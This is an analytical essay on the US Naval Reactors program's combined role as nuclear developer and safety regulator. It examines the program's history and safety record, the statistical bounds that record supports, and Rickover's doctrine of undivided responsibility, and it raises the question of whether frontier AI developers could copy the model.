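# Naval Reactors: a nuclear developer that regulates its own safety, and whether frontier AI could copy it

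## What Naval Reactors does and how it came to hold both jobs

Naval Reactors is the United States government office responsible for the nuclear reactors that power the Navy's submarines and aircraft carriers. It belongs to both the Department of the Navy and the Department of Energy, and a single director heads both halves. Its engineers and contractors design the reactors, buy the parts, oversee construction and train the crews. The office also writes and enforces the safety rules for those reactors. Captain (later Admiral) Hyman G. Rickover founded it in 1948 and ran it until 1982. Official documents often call it the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program.

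An organization that must both develop a technology and regulate its safety has a combined mandate, and the usual advice is to avoid one. Suppose an inspector finds a flaw in a coolant pipe weld six weeks before a submarine is due to sail, and redoing the weld will take three months. The evidence on how dangerous the flaw is will probably be ambiguous. An engineer responsible only for safety loses little by ordering the repair, but a manager who is also responsible for the delivery date and the budget would miss the date and spend more. He could decide against the repair without being dishonest, just by reading each uncertain number a little optimistically. Over decades of such decisions, the errors would tend toward leniency, and outsiders would have trouble noticing because no second body has the job of disagreeing. Similar reasoning led Congress in the 1970s to break up the Atomic Energy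 Commission (AEC), which had both promoted and regulated civilian nuclear power.

The Department of Energy's *The U.S. Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program* (2025), an official brochure with figures as of December 2024, reports more than 7,600 reactor-years of operation (a reactor-year is one reactor running for one year) without a reactor accident or any release of radioactivity that harmed people or the environment. A reactor accident ordinarily means an event that damages the reactor's core or releases a significant amount of its radioactivity. This is the program's own claim, so it needs checking before anyone relies on it heavily. If it holds up, it counts against the standard objection, under which Naval Reactors should have had a serious accident by now.

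Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, write many of their own safety rules and largely judge for themselves whether they have kept them. Anyone who wants to defend that arrangement could cite the nuclear Navy. Whether the comparison works depends on what Naval Reactors does and on the reactors it oversees.

### How a naval reactor works and how it can fail

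Every American nuclear warship now in service uses a pressurized-water reactor. Uranium atoms split in the core and give off heat. Pumps push water through the core in a closed, welded loop, the primary system, under enough pressure to keep the water from boiling. The hot water then runs through a steam generator, where its heat crosses a watertight metal boundary and boils water in a second loop at lower pressure. The steam spins the turbines that turn the propellers and make the ship's electricity, then condenses and returns to the steam generator. No step needs air, so food for the crew is the main limit on how long a submarine can stay under, according to the Department of Energy brochure.

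Each splitting atom releases neutrons, and those neutrons split further atoms. Control rods, which absorb neutrons, set how fast this chain reaction runs. The water also helps sustain the reaction by slowing the neutrons down, because slow neutrons split uranium more readily than fast ones. When the water heats up, it becomes less dense and slows fewer neutrons, so the power tends to fall without anyone moving the rods. This is a large part of why engineers call such reactors stable, meaning that they can handle ordinary changes in load without an immediate response from the operators.

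The fuel can still overheat. If control rods come out too far or too fast, power can rise faster than the water can carry the heat away. If cooling fails because a pump stops or the loop leaks, the fuel can overheat at normal power or even after the chain reaction has stopped. The fragments of the split atoms keep decaying and give off enough heat to damage a core that has lost its water. This heat is roughly 6 or 7 percent of the earlier power in the first moments after the chain reaction stops and about 1 percent some hours later.

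The main danger to people outside the core from either failure is a release of radioactivity. Nearly all of the radioactivity is inside the fuel. To reach anyone, it has to escape the fuel elements, then the welded primary loop, then the shielded reactor compartment and the ship's hull.

The standard protection against a runaway or an overheating core is a scram, a rapid shutdown in which the control rods go fully into the core and end the chain reaction within seconds. Instruments can trigger a scram automatically when a reading passes its limit, or an operator can order one. A scram is not in itself an accident, and usually means that the protection worked. The core still produces decay heat afterward, so cooling has to continue.

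A scram at a power station costs the owner some revenue. On a submerged submarine, it cuts off the main source of propulsion and electricity until the crew restarts the reactor, and the crew also depends on that reactor for air, water and heat. Whoever sets the scram limits therefore can't consider only what is safest for the reactor, since a limit that trips too easily may endanger the ship. One could argue that the people who set the limits should also answer for the ship's ability to move. That is a real point in favor of a combined mandate, but it doesn't settle the matter, because a separate regulator could learn the same trade-off.

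Unlike those in a power station, reactor parts in a warship must also survive battle shock, run quietly, and handle frequent, rapid changes of power, all close to where the crew sleeps. According to the Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy*, the office's standards for components are therefore stricter than those for civilian reactors, and suppliers need four to eight years to make heavy components.

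### Two posts for one captain

In 1946 Congress created the AEC and gave it sole responsibility for developing atomic energy. The Navy knew how to build submarines, but it could not develop a reactor for one without the commission, which had plenty of other work. That same year the Navy sent Rickover, four other officers and three civilians to the laboratory at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn the little that was then known about reactors. As of 1947 the country had three reactors that made material for weapons and five small research reactors, and none of them produced usable power.

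Rickover returned to Washington and lobbied from within the Bureau of Ships, which designed the Navy's ships. On August 4, 1948, the Navy set up a Nuclear Power Branch inside the bureau and made him its head. In February 1949 he got a second post, in the AEC's Division of Reactor Development, while keeping the first. An agreement between the Navy and the AEC put him in charge of the work for both.

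From then on, Rickover could tell the AEC what the Navy needed and by when, and then agree to the request on the AEC's behalf. In an often-told story, he drafted a letter from the Navy to the AEC and then drafted the AEC's favorable reply. Whether or not it ever happened quite so neatly, his two posts made it possible. They also let him answer a superior in either organization by pointing to his duties in the other.

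Rickover's double appointment put two agencies' work under one person, but it did not by itself combine reactor development with safety regulation. That combination came largely from the AEC, which already had both duties, so its naval branch was responsible for both building reactors and keeping them safe. When Congress later broke up the AEC, the naval branch went with the development side, into what became the Department of Energy, and kept its safety duties.

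The work went fast. In 1949 Rickover's group contracted with Westinghouse to develop the Bettis laboratory in Pittsburgh and work there on a pressurized-water design. In 1950 it contracted with General Electric to study whether a reactor cooled by liquid metal could drive a ship, at the Knolls laboratory in Schenectady, New York. Construction of a full-sized prototype of the pressurized-water design began in August 1950, and shipbuilders laid the keel of USS *Nautilus* in June 1952, nine months before that prototype first sustained a chain reaction. The Navy commissioned *Nautilus* in September 1954, before its reactor had run. In January 1955 the submarine put to sea and signaled that it was under way on nuclear power. That May it traveled 1,100 nautical miles submerged, from New London to San Juan, in 90 hours.

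USS *Seawolf* followed in 1957 with the liquid-metal reactor. The ship operated successfully until its first refueling, but by then Rickover's engineers preferred pressurized water, which every later American nuclear warship has used. The office had paid for two designs, judged both and dropped one, which shows how early it was both building reactors and judging them. The only reason given in the Department of Energy brochure is that experience favored water for naval use, which is not enough to call the decision a regulator overruling a developer.

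### What the law provides

For more than 33 years the arrangement depended heavily on Rickover and on friends in Congress who helped keep him in his job. President Ronald Reagan put the arrangement in writing with Executive Order 12344 on February 1, 1982, the day Rickover left. The order's stated purpose was "preserving the basic structure, policies, and practices developed for this Program in the past" (Reagan Library, 1982).

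The order keeps one unit in each department and requires the same person to head both. That person must have a technical background and experience in naval nuclear propulsion, and may be a civilian or a naval officer, active or retired. The two departments appoint the director with the President's approval. The term is eight years, and the Secretary of Energy and the Secretary of the Navy can shorten or extend it only if both agree, so a Navy secretary who wants a ship sooner than the director thinks safe cannot end the director's term alone. The order does much less to protect against pressure that the director puts on himself.

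An officer who becomes director of Naval Reactors is nominated for the grade of admiral, with four stars, a high rank for the head of a technical office. The Navy's organization chart shows Naval Reactors as a division of the Naval Sea Systems Command, whose own commander is normally a three-star vice admiral. The director reports to the Chief of Naval Operations, the Navy's top officer, and has direct access to the Secretary of Energy, who sits in the cabinet, and the Secretary of the Navy, who works under the Secretary of Defense.

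The 1982 order offered limited protection because a later president could revoke it. In October 1984 Congress passed section 1634 of Public Law 98-525, a single sentence that keeps the order's provisions in force until changed by law. It is now section 2511 in the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. In 1999 Public Law 106-65 placed the office inside the new National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons. That statute, reproduced in OpenJurist's *50 USC 2406*, makes the director an NNSA deputy administrator as well, reporting to the Secretary of Energy through the NNSA's head. The director kept direct access to the secretary, and the rest of the order also remained in force.

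Of the six directors who have left the job since Rickover, four served within about five months of the full eight-year term. Admiral Kinnaird McKee, Rickover's immediate successor, left after less than seven years, and Admiral John Richardson left after less than three to become Chief of Naval Operations. Admiral William Houston, who took over in January 2024, is only the eighth director since the 1940s.

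### Developer, regulator and, in part, operator

Reagan's order lists the director's powers by department and does not sort them by kind. Sorted by kind, they look roughly like this:

| Kind of power | What the director has charge of |
|---|---|
| Developer | Research, design, procurement, construction, testing, overhaul, refueling and final disposal of propulsion plants; direct supervision of the Bettis and Knolls laboratories and the prototype reactors; money and contracts |
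| Regulator | The safety of the reactors and the control of radiation; setting and enforcing standards to protect workers, operators, the public and the environment; inspection and certification |
| Operator | Operating practices and procedures; maintenance; the training of crews; a required say in who gets to supervise, run or maintain a plant |

The sorting is a bit artificial, because the order lists inspection and certification alongside design and construction without marking them as a different kind of activity. For Naval Reactors, certifying a plant is one more step in getting it to sea, while an independent regulator would regard it as the point where its own authority begins.

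Most of the physical work happens outside the office. A contractor, Fluor Marine Propulsion, runs the laboratories, and another, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buys the major components from private manufacturers. Two private shipyards build the ships, and four public yards help maintain them. Engineers at headquarters set the standards and specifications, and headquarters representatives at the sites watch the work. The office is therefore a customer with enforcement powers over shipyards and suppliers, and its interest in a sound product can make it demanding. The standard objection to self-regulation applies most strongly to headquarters' own decisions, where the people who approve a design or accept a delay also have to answer for the program's cost and schedule.

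The current director's testimony shows one person doing both jobs. In *Statement of Admiral William Houston*, Houston (2026) asked a Senate subcommittee in April for money to finish the reactor plant of the first Columbia-class submarine, which he called the Navy's number-one acquisition priority. He also credited "tightly focused and transparent regulatory oversight" with strengthening trust in his office, and reported that he had led the sea trials of two submarines in 2025. The Navy wants the first Columbia-class boat on patrol in 2031, so he works under the schedule pressure that, according to the standard objection, causes the trouble.

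The operator's powers are the least complete of the three. Naval Reactors runs reactors on land and on moored ships for training and testing, but at sea the crew runs the plant, and Houston describes the plants in the fleet as "entrusted to our military leaders and commanding officers." The order does not give the director command of a ship. The captain and the fleet commanders above him decide where a submarine goes, how deep it dives and what risks it takes on a mission. The order covers only propulsion plants and the facilities that serve them, which by implication leaves the hull, the ballast system, the sonar and the weapons to other parts of the Navy. This boundary matters for reading the safety record, because the Navy has lost two nuclear submarines at sea, *Thresher* in 1963 and *Scorpion* in 1968, and a submarine can sink for reasons unrelated to its reactor.

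### The program today

The newest official count is in the Department of Energy's *Naval Reactors FY 2027 Congressional Justification*, the office's budget request for the fiscal year that began this month. For the four years after that, the office plans to support 96 reactor plants, including those of 66 submarines, 11 aircraft carriers, and 3 research, development and training platforms. Carriers have two reactors each, so if the submarines and platforms have one each, the list accounts for 91 plants and leaves out five. Nuclear-powered ships make up over 35 percent of the Navy's major combatants. According to the American Nuclear Society's *Access anywhere, anytime* (2026), they have traveled more than 179 million miles on nuclear power.

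The request is for $2.39 billion, up 12 percent from the year before, and covers only the Energy Department's side; the Navy pays for the ships. A new building in Idaho for handling spent fuel accounts for more than the entire increase. Technology development would get about $877 million. Program direction, which covers the supervising federal staff, would get $72 million, or 3 percent of the total. A comparatively small headquarters makes the major technical decisions for an enterprise whose two laboratories employ nearly 8,000 people and whose six shipyards employ about 70,000.

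## How good the safety record is, and how far it can be checked

In its brochure, the Department of Energy claims that "there has never been a reactor accident" or a harmful release of radioactivity. It does not define "reactor accident" alongside the claim, and its statement about releases covers only those that did harm. The ordinary meaning of "reactor accident" excludes a small coolant leak and the sinking of a submarine whose core stays intact. The claim therefore does not mean that nothing serious has ever gone wrong.

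The program has used nearly the same words since at least 2009, when they appeared on an NNSA web page that is now archived. Only the totals have grown. The 2015 mileage below comes from NNSA's *The United States Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program*, and the latest figure comes from the American Nuclear Society.

| Date | Reactor-years, more than | Miles on nuclear power, more than |
|---|---|---|
| 2003 | 5,400 | 128 million |
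| 2009 | 5,900 | 139 million |
| 2015 | not given | 151 million |
| December 2024 | 7,600 | 177 million |
| April 2026 | not given | 179 million |

Between 2003 and the end of 2024 the total rose by 2,200 reactor-years, or about 105 a year. The program had 97 reactors at the end of that period, so it appears to count every reactor in service for the whole calendar year, including months when the ship is tied to a pier or in a shipyard with the reactor shut down. This method isn't improper, but it means that 7,600 reactor-years of service include considerably fewer years of running at power.

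### What a clean record can establish

If accidents happen independently at a constant rate of λ per reactor-year, the chance of having none in N reactor-years is e^(−λN). A clean record is reasonably consistent with any rate that keeps this chance at 5 percent or more. Since −ln(0.05) is almost exactly 3, the highest such rate is about 3/N, which statisticians call the rule of three.

With N at 7,600, the upper bound is 0.0004 accidents per reactor-year, or about one every 2,500 reactor-years. If the true rate were higher, the program would have had less than a 5 percent chance of operating for 7,600 reactor-years without an accident.

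At a rate of one accident per 2,500 reactor-years, a fleet of 97 reactors would have an accident about every 26 years. The record is just barely compatible with a program that should have expected three accidents by now and had none through luck. Much lower rates fit the record better, so luck is not the likely explanation, but the count of accidents can't rule it out.

Additional accident-free years lower the bound slowly. It was one in 1,800 in 2003, and 21 more years without an accident lowered it to one in 2,500. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, the program would need a total of 30,000 accident-free reactor-years, which would take about another 230 years at the present fleet size. Any evidence that naval reactors are much safer than one in 2,500 has to come from the engineering, the inspections and the history of smaller failures.

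The formula's assumptions are also doubtful. It pools the plants of the 1950s with today's, and it would credit the new Columbia-class reactor, which has never been to sea, with the record of every earlier design. The reactors also share designs, suppliers and a headquarters. If they share a hidden flaw too, the 7,600 reactor-years amount to far fewer than 7,600 independent tests.

### The comparison with civilian reactors

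For the question of the combined mandate, the more useful comparison is with civilian reactors, many of which answer to a separate regulator. If civilian reactors have had k core melts in M reactor-years, a program with the same underlying rate would get through 7,600 reactor-years without one with probability e^(−7,600k/M). Here is what that gives for a range of rates:

| Core melts per reactor-year | Expected number in 7,600 reactor-years | Chance of having none |
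|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.6 | 0.05% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 3.8 | 2% |
| 1 in 2,500 | 3.0 | 5% |
| 1 in 4,000 | 1.9 | 15% |
| 1 in 5,000 | 1.5 | 22% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.8 | 47% |

Where the world's civilian reactors belong in this table depends on what counts as a melt. An accident that melts several cores at one power station can count as one event or several. Some people would include early experimental plants, and some would include partial melting of a few fuel elements, while others would count only the destruction of a large part of a core at a commercial station. Doubling the count squares the probability that the Navy would have had no melts at the civilian rate. At one melt in 5,000 reactor-years, that probability is 22 percent, so the Navy's record is unremarkable. With twice as many melts in the same number of reactor-years, it falls to 5 percent, which most statisticians would call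 significant.

The naval record is better than the civilian one by more than luck could explain only if the civilian rate is at least one melt per 2,500 reactor-years. Anyone who claims this should show the count behind it. The brochure says the program's record surpasses that of "any other national or international nuclear program" but gives no count.

Even a clear statistical safety advantage would be weak evidence for the combined mandate, because naval plants differ from power stations in many other ways. They are much smaller. By the Energy Department's figures, all the spent fuel from nuclear warships makes up about 0.05 percent of the spent fuel in the United States, although naval fuel is so much more concentrated that the gap in energy produced is narrower. A power station runs near full power for most of the year, while a warship often needs only a fraction of what its reactor can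 produce. A small core that has been running at low power produces less decay heat after a shutdown, so its operators have more time to respond if cooling fails. They can also use the surrounding seawater for cooling.

According to *Environmental Monitoring and Disposal of Radioactive Wastes from U.S. Naval Nuclear-Powered Ships* (Mueller, Blackburn and Gellender, 2026), a ship now needs at most one refueling in its life, so workers seldom have to open the reactor. Other differences, such as battle shock and rapid changes of power, make naval reactors harder to run safely than civilian ones. Nobody has a good way to weigh these differences against each other. A worldwide civilian count is also a flawed comparison because it mixes countries that have independent regulators with countries that don't.

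### Two reactors on the seabed

USS *Thresher* sank on April 10, 1963, about 200 miles off New England, in 8,500 feet of water. USS *Scorpion* sank in deeper water on May 22, 1968, about 400 miles from the Azores. Everyone aboard both ships died. The program counts neither loss as a reactor accident.

The evidence for leaving them out comes from samples taken near the wrecks. Navy and laboratory teams collected water and sediment near *Thresher* soon after the sinking and again in 1965, 1977, 1983, 1986 and 1998. They also took samples near *Scorpion*, returning in 1979, 1986 and 1998. Mueller and colleagues report that no sample from either site had any sign of radioactivity from the fuel. The sediment did contain cobalt-60, a radioactive metal that forms when particles of worn steel and other alloys pass through the core with the cooling water. The highest reading in 1998 was 2.02 picocuries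 per gram, less than a tenth of the natural radioactivity in the same sediment. (A picocurie is a trillionth of a curie, a unit of radioactivity.) The teams detected no cobalt-60 in the water or marine life.

The cobalt came from the ships' coolant systems, so those systems must have opened to the sea at least a little. If the fuel had melted, its radioactivity could have escaped too, rather than staying sealed inside the vessel. The absence of fuel products in the samples is therefore decent evidence that both cores survived the sinking. The fuel may well stay intact for a long time, since the Navy estimates that its cladding corrodes by only a few millionths of an inch a year. But the last of these surveys was 28 years ago.

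The samples can't show why the ships sank. Accounts of *Thresher*'s loss include a scram, an emergency shutdown of the reactor. A submarine taking on water needs propulsion to drive toward the surface. If its reactor shuts down and the crew can't restart it in time, the ship may be lost even though the shutdown protected the core. The official count would then stay at zero, although the propulsion plant had failed the crew.

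The claim's largest weakness is that it counts only reactor accidents, when a naval reactor has to keep the ship moving as well as avoid melting. If we instead count sinkings in which the loss of reactor power played a part, and include *Thresher* among them, there is one event in 7,600 reactor-years. That raises the 95 percent upper bound from 3/N to about 4.7/N, or one in 1,600 reactor-years.

*Scorpion* also carried two torpedoes with nuclear warheads. The teams tested their samples from 1986 and 1998 for plutonium and found only the levels that weapons tests have left everywhere. Naval Reactors was never responsible for the warheads, so a leak from them would not have counted against its record either.

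### Leaks and routine releases

Coolant leaks are less serious than a damaged core and harder to trace from outside. Primary coolant carries cobalt-60 and similar wear products, along with traces of fission products from uranium impurities in the metal around the fuel. Nearly all the dangerous material stays inside the fuel elements as long as they are intact. A leak becomes a reactor accident only if so much water escapes that the core overheats, or if the fuel was already damaged.

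Known leaks include those from USS *Guardfish* in 1973 and from USS *Houston*, which came to light in 2008. The Navy's annual environmental report doesn't break its totals down by ship, but the totals limit how much any one leak could have released. According to Mueller and colleagues, all the Navy's nuclear ships and their bases and shipyards together have released less than 0.002 curie of long-lived gamma radioactivity within 12 miles of shore in every year since 1971, including in foreign harbors. Farther out, the yearly total has been 0.4 curie or less since 1973. If these totals are complete, neither leak could have put more than 0.4 curie into the open ocean in any one year, or more than 0.002 curie into coastal water. Both amounts are far below what a damaged core could release.

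The totals exclude tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that filters cannot remove from water, and carbon-14. The Navy releases up to 200 curies of tritium a year, nearly all of it far from shore, and up to 100 curies of carbon-14. There is a reasonable case for treating them separately, because both give off weak radiation and the oceans naturally contain enormous amounts of each. The totals are also given only as "less than 0.002 curie" for each of 55 years, so an outsider can't tell from them whether releases in a given year were ten times those of the year before.

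Harbor measurements give some independent support for the safety record. In 2025 the Navy took 1,306 sediment samples in the 11 harbor areas it monitors, and none contained detectable cobalt-60. In earlier years it had found low levels from past work near a few piers.

Some samples contained cesium-137, a product of splitting uranium and an obvious thing to look for after fuel damage. The Navy says its reactors were not the source because naval fuel retains fission products. That reasoning is circular as a test of whether the fuel ever failed, because it assumes the fuel did not. The better argument, which Mueller and colleagues also make, is that the cesium levels match the fallout from old weapons tests found throughout the environment.

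The strongest environmental evidence probably comes from shipyards that closed. Mare Island in California worked on nuclear ships from 1956 to 1995, and Charleston in South Carolina from 1962 to 1994. Before giving them up, the Navy surveyed more than 5 million square feet of surfaces and analyzed more than 40,000 samples at each yard. It found only traces of cobalt-60 in a few places, totaling about as much radioactivity as a household smoke detector. Shipyard workers did both the cleaning and the surveying, which is less than ideal, but the states and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) did their own surveys and agreed with the results. Decades of sloppy work would have been difficult to clean up so completely.

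The program cites these closures as proof that it has avoided expensive cleanups at shipyards, which is fair. But its own laboratories and prototype sites do need expensive cleanup. Houston told the Senate in April that the program has about $7 billion in environmental liabilities, much of it in old facilities that must be removed. This is mostly the ordinary cost of ending nuclear work and doesn't point to any accident.

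### Doses and disputed injuries

A hidden accident might also show up in workers' radiation doses. These are measured in rem, a unit based on radiation's likely effect on the body, and the federal limit for a nuclear worker is 5 rem a year. *Occupational Radiation Exposure from U.S. Naval Nuclear Plants and Their Support Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Bradford, 2026) reports that in 2025 the average monitored shipyard worker received 0.009 rem and the average member of the fleet received 0.006 rem. Nobody has received more than 2 rem in a year since 1979.

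The total dose for all monitored people was 340 rem in 2025, up from 265 the year before. The source report attributes the rise in the shipyards to more ships in overhaul. The total is still about 2 percent of its 1966 peak, although the fleet has 17 percent more nuclear ships than it did then. These figures exclude doses at the program's Energy Department sites, which *Occupational Radiation Exposure from Naval Reactors' Department of Energy Facilities* (Mueller, Caskey and Tyson, 2026) covers separately.

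The program adopted the 5-rem limit in 1967, 27 years before it became binding on civilian plants. This counts in favor of a regulator that knows the work well enough to see what is achievable. But the unbroken run of compliance began in 1968 according to the brochure and in 1969 according to the dose report, so presumably somebody went over the limit in the first year or two.

No one in the program has ever received 10 rem from external radiation in a single event, the level at which the Energy Department must appoint an accident investigation board. This may be the official claim most useful to outsiders, because the threshold is numerical and has barely changed over the years. A reactor accident with people nearby would quite possibly have exposed someone to that dose.

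Smaller events are much harder to follow. The program calls its more serious lapses in handling radioactivity "radiological incidents," and senior staff at headquarters review each one. As performance improved, officials widened the definition to include smaller and smaller mistakes. That is a sensible way to keep people alert, but it also means, as Mueller and colleagues concede in the dose report, that incident counts can't show whether performance has improved or worsened. Any outside tally of naval nuclear incidents has the same problem, because a list assembled from press reports and released documents will mix events from different decades that met different definitions. A longer list may only mean that sailors reported more.

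The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) keeps its own count of compensation claims from veterans who believe that radiation from naval reactors made them ill, and it differs sharply from the Navy's. The dose report's table of claims, which also covers shipyard workers, lists 1,902 filed and 73 awarded over the life of the program. In 2020 the program discovered that the VA's data had been incomplete and added 43 missing awards to the table. Since 2023 it has left out new VA claims. A footnote explains why and reports that in 2025 alone veterans filed 1,640 claims and the VA made 128 awards, more awards than the table shows for the life of the program.

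The Navy considers all of these awards unjustified, the 73 as well as the 128, and it has a decent scientific case. Of the veterans who received awards in 2025, 89 percent had lifetime doses under 1 rem, and the highest dose was 6 rem. By the standard estimate, 1 rem over a career raises a person's risk of dying of cancer from 20 percent to 20.04 percent. The surge in awards followed a 2022 law that made it easier for veterans to claim for toxic exposures in general, and the VA weighs factors other than cause, including whether the illness began during service. An award is therefore weak evidence that a reactor harmed the veteran.

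Dropping the claims is still a reason to trust the table less. The organization whose safety is in question stopped counting them because it disagreed with another agency's decisions. To its credit, it disclosed this in a footnote, which lets readers add the numbers back.

The program shows a milder version of the same habit when it presents research on cancer. In the brochure, the Energy Department describes four large studies of submariners and shipyard workers and reports that none found a cancer risk from radiation. In the dose report, Mueller and colleagues add that another study, of a more limited group, found a slight rise in leukemia with increasing dose. One small positive result among many negative ones may be due to chance, but people who read only the brochure would not know of it.

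### How much an outsider can believe

Nearly all the numbers above come from the program. Its staff write the annual reports, and the director approves them. Much of the text carries over from year to year. For example, the 2026 dose report still refers to a quarterly report to Congress by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the independent regulator of civilian reactors, although a 1995 law made that report annual.

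Outside checks exist, but several are old. The EPA published its latest harbor surveys in 2005. Their results matched the Navy's, and the brochure still cites EPA surveys in the present tense. Washington State took samples jointly with the Puget Sound shipyard as recently as July 2025. In 1983 the National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health, a federal research agency, examined the radiation controls at the Portsmouth shipyard and judged it extremely unlikely that accidents there had gone unreported or doses undocumented. In 1991 congressional auditors reached similarly favorable conclusions about the laboratories. None of these bodies was responsible for certifying the fleet's reactors.

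Civilian plants have an outside regulator, the NRC, which publishes its criteria for an "abnormal occurrence" and reports every event that meets them. For fiscal year 2025 it listed nine, mostly in medicine and industry, and none at a commercial power plant. The Navy compares its own events with similar criteria and reports that none has ever met them, but the same organization runs the program, judges the events and reports the results.

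How much secrecy weakens the bound depends on how likely one thinks outsiders were to learn of a naval reactor accident. If that probability is q, the upper bound on the true accident rate becomes 3/(qN), because a clean public record limits only the rate of accidents that would have become public. If q is 0.9, the bound rises only slightly, from one in 2,500 to about one in 2,300. If q is 0.5, it rises to one in 1,300.

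For a large accident, q should be close to 1. A major release in or near a harbor would leave fission products for state laboratories to find, and authorities at more than 150 foreign ports have had reason to look. The program has trained over 158,000 people to operate its plants, many of whom left the Navy long ago. It has also sent its spent fuel to Idaho for examination since 1957, so many people would have handled a melted core. The program seems very unlikely to have kept all those people quiet for decades, so an outsider can be nearly certain that no American naval reactor has had an accident that contaminated a populated coast.

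The claim that no core has ever suffered any damage deserves somewhat less confidence. If a few fuel elements overheated on a submarine in mid-ocean, they might release almost nothing beyond the primary system, and the evidence would stay in classified files. Sailors in the program have at times falsified records and cheated on exams, so the records could also be wrong. Still, the claim is probably true, since the low doses, the clean sediment and the intact fuel in the two sunken ships are all consistent with it, and no public evidence contradicts it.

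Outsiders can say very little about near misses. A safety regulator would most want to know how often a crew came within one more mistake of damaging a core, which would be far more informative than another year without an accident. The program collects this information and reviews it at headquarters, but it does not publish a count that can be compared across years.

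## Explanation one: technical leadership and undivided responsibility

Naval Reactors credits its record mainly to its engineers. In its view, a reactor stays safe when technically competent people are responsible for the whole result. It thinks a separate safety office weakens that responsibility, because everyone else can then treat safety as that office's job. If this is right, then contrary to the standard objection, taking safety regulation away from the developer would make the developer less careful, and the combined mandate would help explain the clean record.

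### Rickover's doctrine

Rickover set out this view eight weeks after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, a civilian power station in Pennsylvania. A House subcommittee asked him how he kept naval reactors safe. In *Statement of Admiral H. G. Rickover, USN*, Rickover (1979) answered that he had no simple method to offer, but that he had some principles, which he thought worked only together.

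Rickover wanted the people who made technical decisions to understand the technology. He ridiculed the idea that a management degree prepares someone to run any program, and said that he took good engineers and made managers of them. He also wanted one person to be responsible for everything. He argued that the work would have failed if different officials had been in charge of research, construction, operation and repair, because when several people share responsibility, nobody is responsible. He compared such arrangements to Thomas Nast's cartoon of the Tweed Ring, in which corrupt New York politicians stand in a circle, each pointing at his neighbor.

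Suppose a pump and the valve next to it both meet their specifications, but the pump's vibration slowly loosens the valve. The office responsible for pumps has done its job, and so has the office responsible for valves. Someone responsible for the whole plant would still be accountable for a leak, so he has a reason to look for the vibration before it causes one. He also has to be able to recognize the problem, which is why Rickover wanted competence and responsibility in the same person.

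Naval Reactors applies the same reasoning to safety offices. The most detailed public account comes from NASA (2003), whose safety specialists studied the program as a possible model for human spaceflight. They reported that the program had built safety into everyone's work so thoroughly that it did not need a separate safety or quality office. The head of the Knolls laboratory insisted that outside reviews do not reduce the responsibility of the people doing the work.

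Inspectors may still weaken an engineer's sense of responsibility for his design. If he knows they will check it, he may start to treat passing the inspection as the goal, and if they miss a flaw, he can say that they approved the design. The inspectors also usually know the design less well than he does. NASA's team described this as an "independence dilemma", in which reviewers who are further from a program tend to have less current and specific knowledge of it. A reviewer who is both independent and well informed would be best, but the team considered that difficult to achieve.

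Undivided responsibility also makes one person weigh both sides of a trade-off. Rickover told the subcommittee that people often pressed him to cut radiation shielding so that new ships could be smaller and lighter. He refused because removing 100 tons of shielding from a typical submarine would have made it only 2 percent lighter and raised the crew's radiation exposure to ten times the existing level. But program officials also say that an early prototype had so many safety interlocks that it could not stay running until Rickover had some of them disabled. An outside regulator with no duty to get a ship to sea would have had less reason to disable any interlocks.

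Part of the testimony weakens Rickover's own case. He warned that people who have put years into a project and feel personally responsible for it become possessive and keep hoping it will work despite the evidence. This is close to the standard objection to a combined mandate, and the possessiveness comes from the same sense of ownership he wanted his engineers to have. His remedy was for the person in charge to set an example by stopping work and rebuilding equipment whatever the cost, as he said he had done several times. The doctrine therefore depends on a leader who resists a bias it tends to produce, and on procedures that catch the bias in everyone else.

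### The people who have to agree

In 2003 about 380 people worked at headquarters, some 300 of them engineers by NASA's count. Another 240 worked in field offices at the laboratories, shipyards and contractors. About 25 section heads reported directly to the director. Below them were generally only two levels, group heads and the "cognizant engineers" who looked after particular equipment or a technical subject.

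The sections overlap on purpose. Some look after a system, such as the piping that carries the coolant, or a type of component, such as valves. Others cover a subject, such as materials or reactor safety. Project officers look after particular ships, including their cost and schedule. The managers of systems and components have technical authority, which is the power to set technical requirements and decide whether to allow a departure from them. A problem with one valve will usually involve several sections, and none of them can command the others.

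The sections coordinate through concurrence, the written agreement that every affected section must give before headquarters acts. Concurrence covers a great many decisions. In slides for a public hearing at about the same time, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program stated that headquarters gives technical approval for almost every design detail and procedure.

NASA's description is probably reliable on what the rules are, since Naval Reactors' director of reactor safety helped write it and signed for its accuracy. It is weaker evidence of how well people follow them, because the team met with the program on only five days between October 2002 and June 2003, and one of those was a training seminar.

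### A valve change, from proposal to sea

The steps below come from NASA's account, but the valve is invented. Suppose crews on one class of submarine complain that the seal on a valve in the primary system wears out too quickly. An engineer at Knolls, which designed the plant, finds a tougher material for the seal. Crews would have to open the system less often, which would lower their radiation dose. But the new seal grips the valve's stem more tightly, so the valve takes nine seconds to close instead of six. During a leak, the reactor would lose water for three more seconds.

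The engineer writes a recommendation, and Knolls specialists in related fields review it. The laboratory has to form its own view without first asking headquarters to agree. If a specialist thinks nine seconds is too slow and the engineer disagrees, the recommendation has to include the objection and the reasons for not following it. Because this objection concerns reactor safety, someone must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager.

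Knolls also has a safety committee that reports to the general manager independently of the engineers doing the work. It can comment on the valve but cannot approve or reject it. The general manager settles any remaining disagreement, so a safety objection can stop the valve at the laboratory only if he agrees with it. The objection should still reach headquarters in writing.

The author also sends the recommendation to interested engineers at Bettis, the other laboratory. For an entirely new plant, headquarters chooses one laboratory to lead the design. The other reviews the details as the work proceeds and leads on some components. Headquarters doesn't normally rework the laboratories' calculations, but it can have one laboratory review the other's work when it wants a thorough check. This partly avoids the independence dilemma, because the reviewers know naval reactors about as well as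 the designers do but didn't make the choices under review.

The check was probably stronger in 2003 than it is now. Bechtel then ran Bettis and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Knolls, so the reviewers and the designers worked for different companies. A single contractor now runs both laboratories, and its management could in principle pressure both groups.

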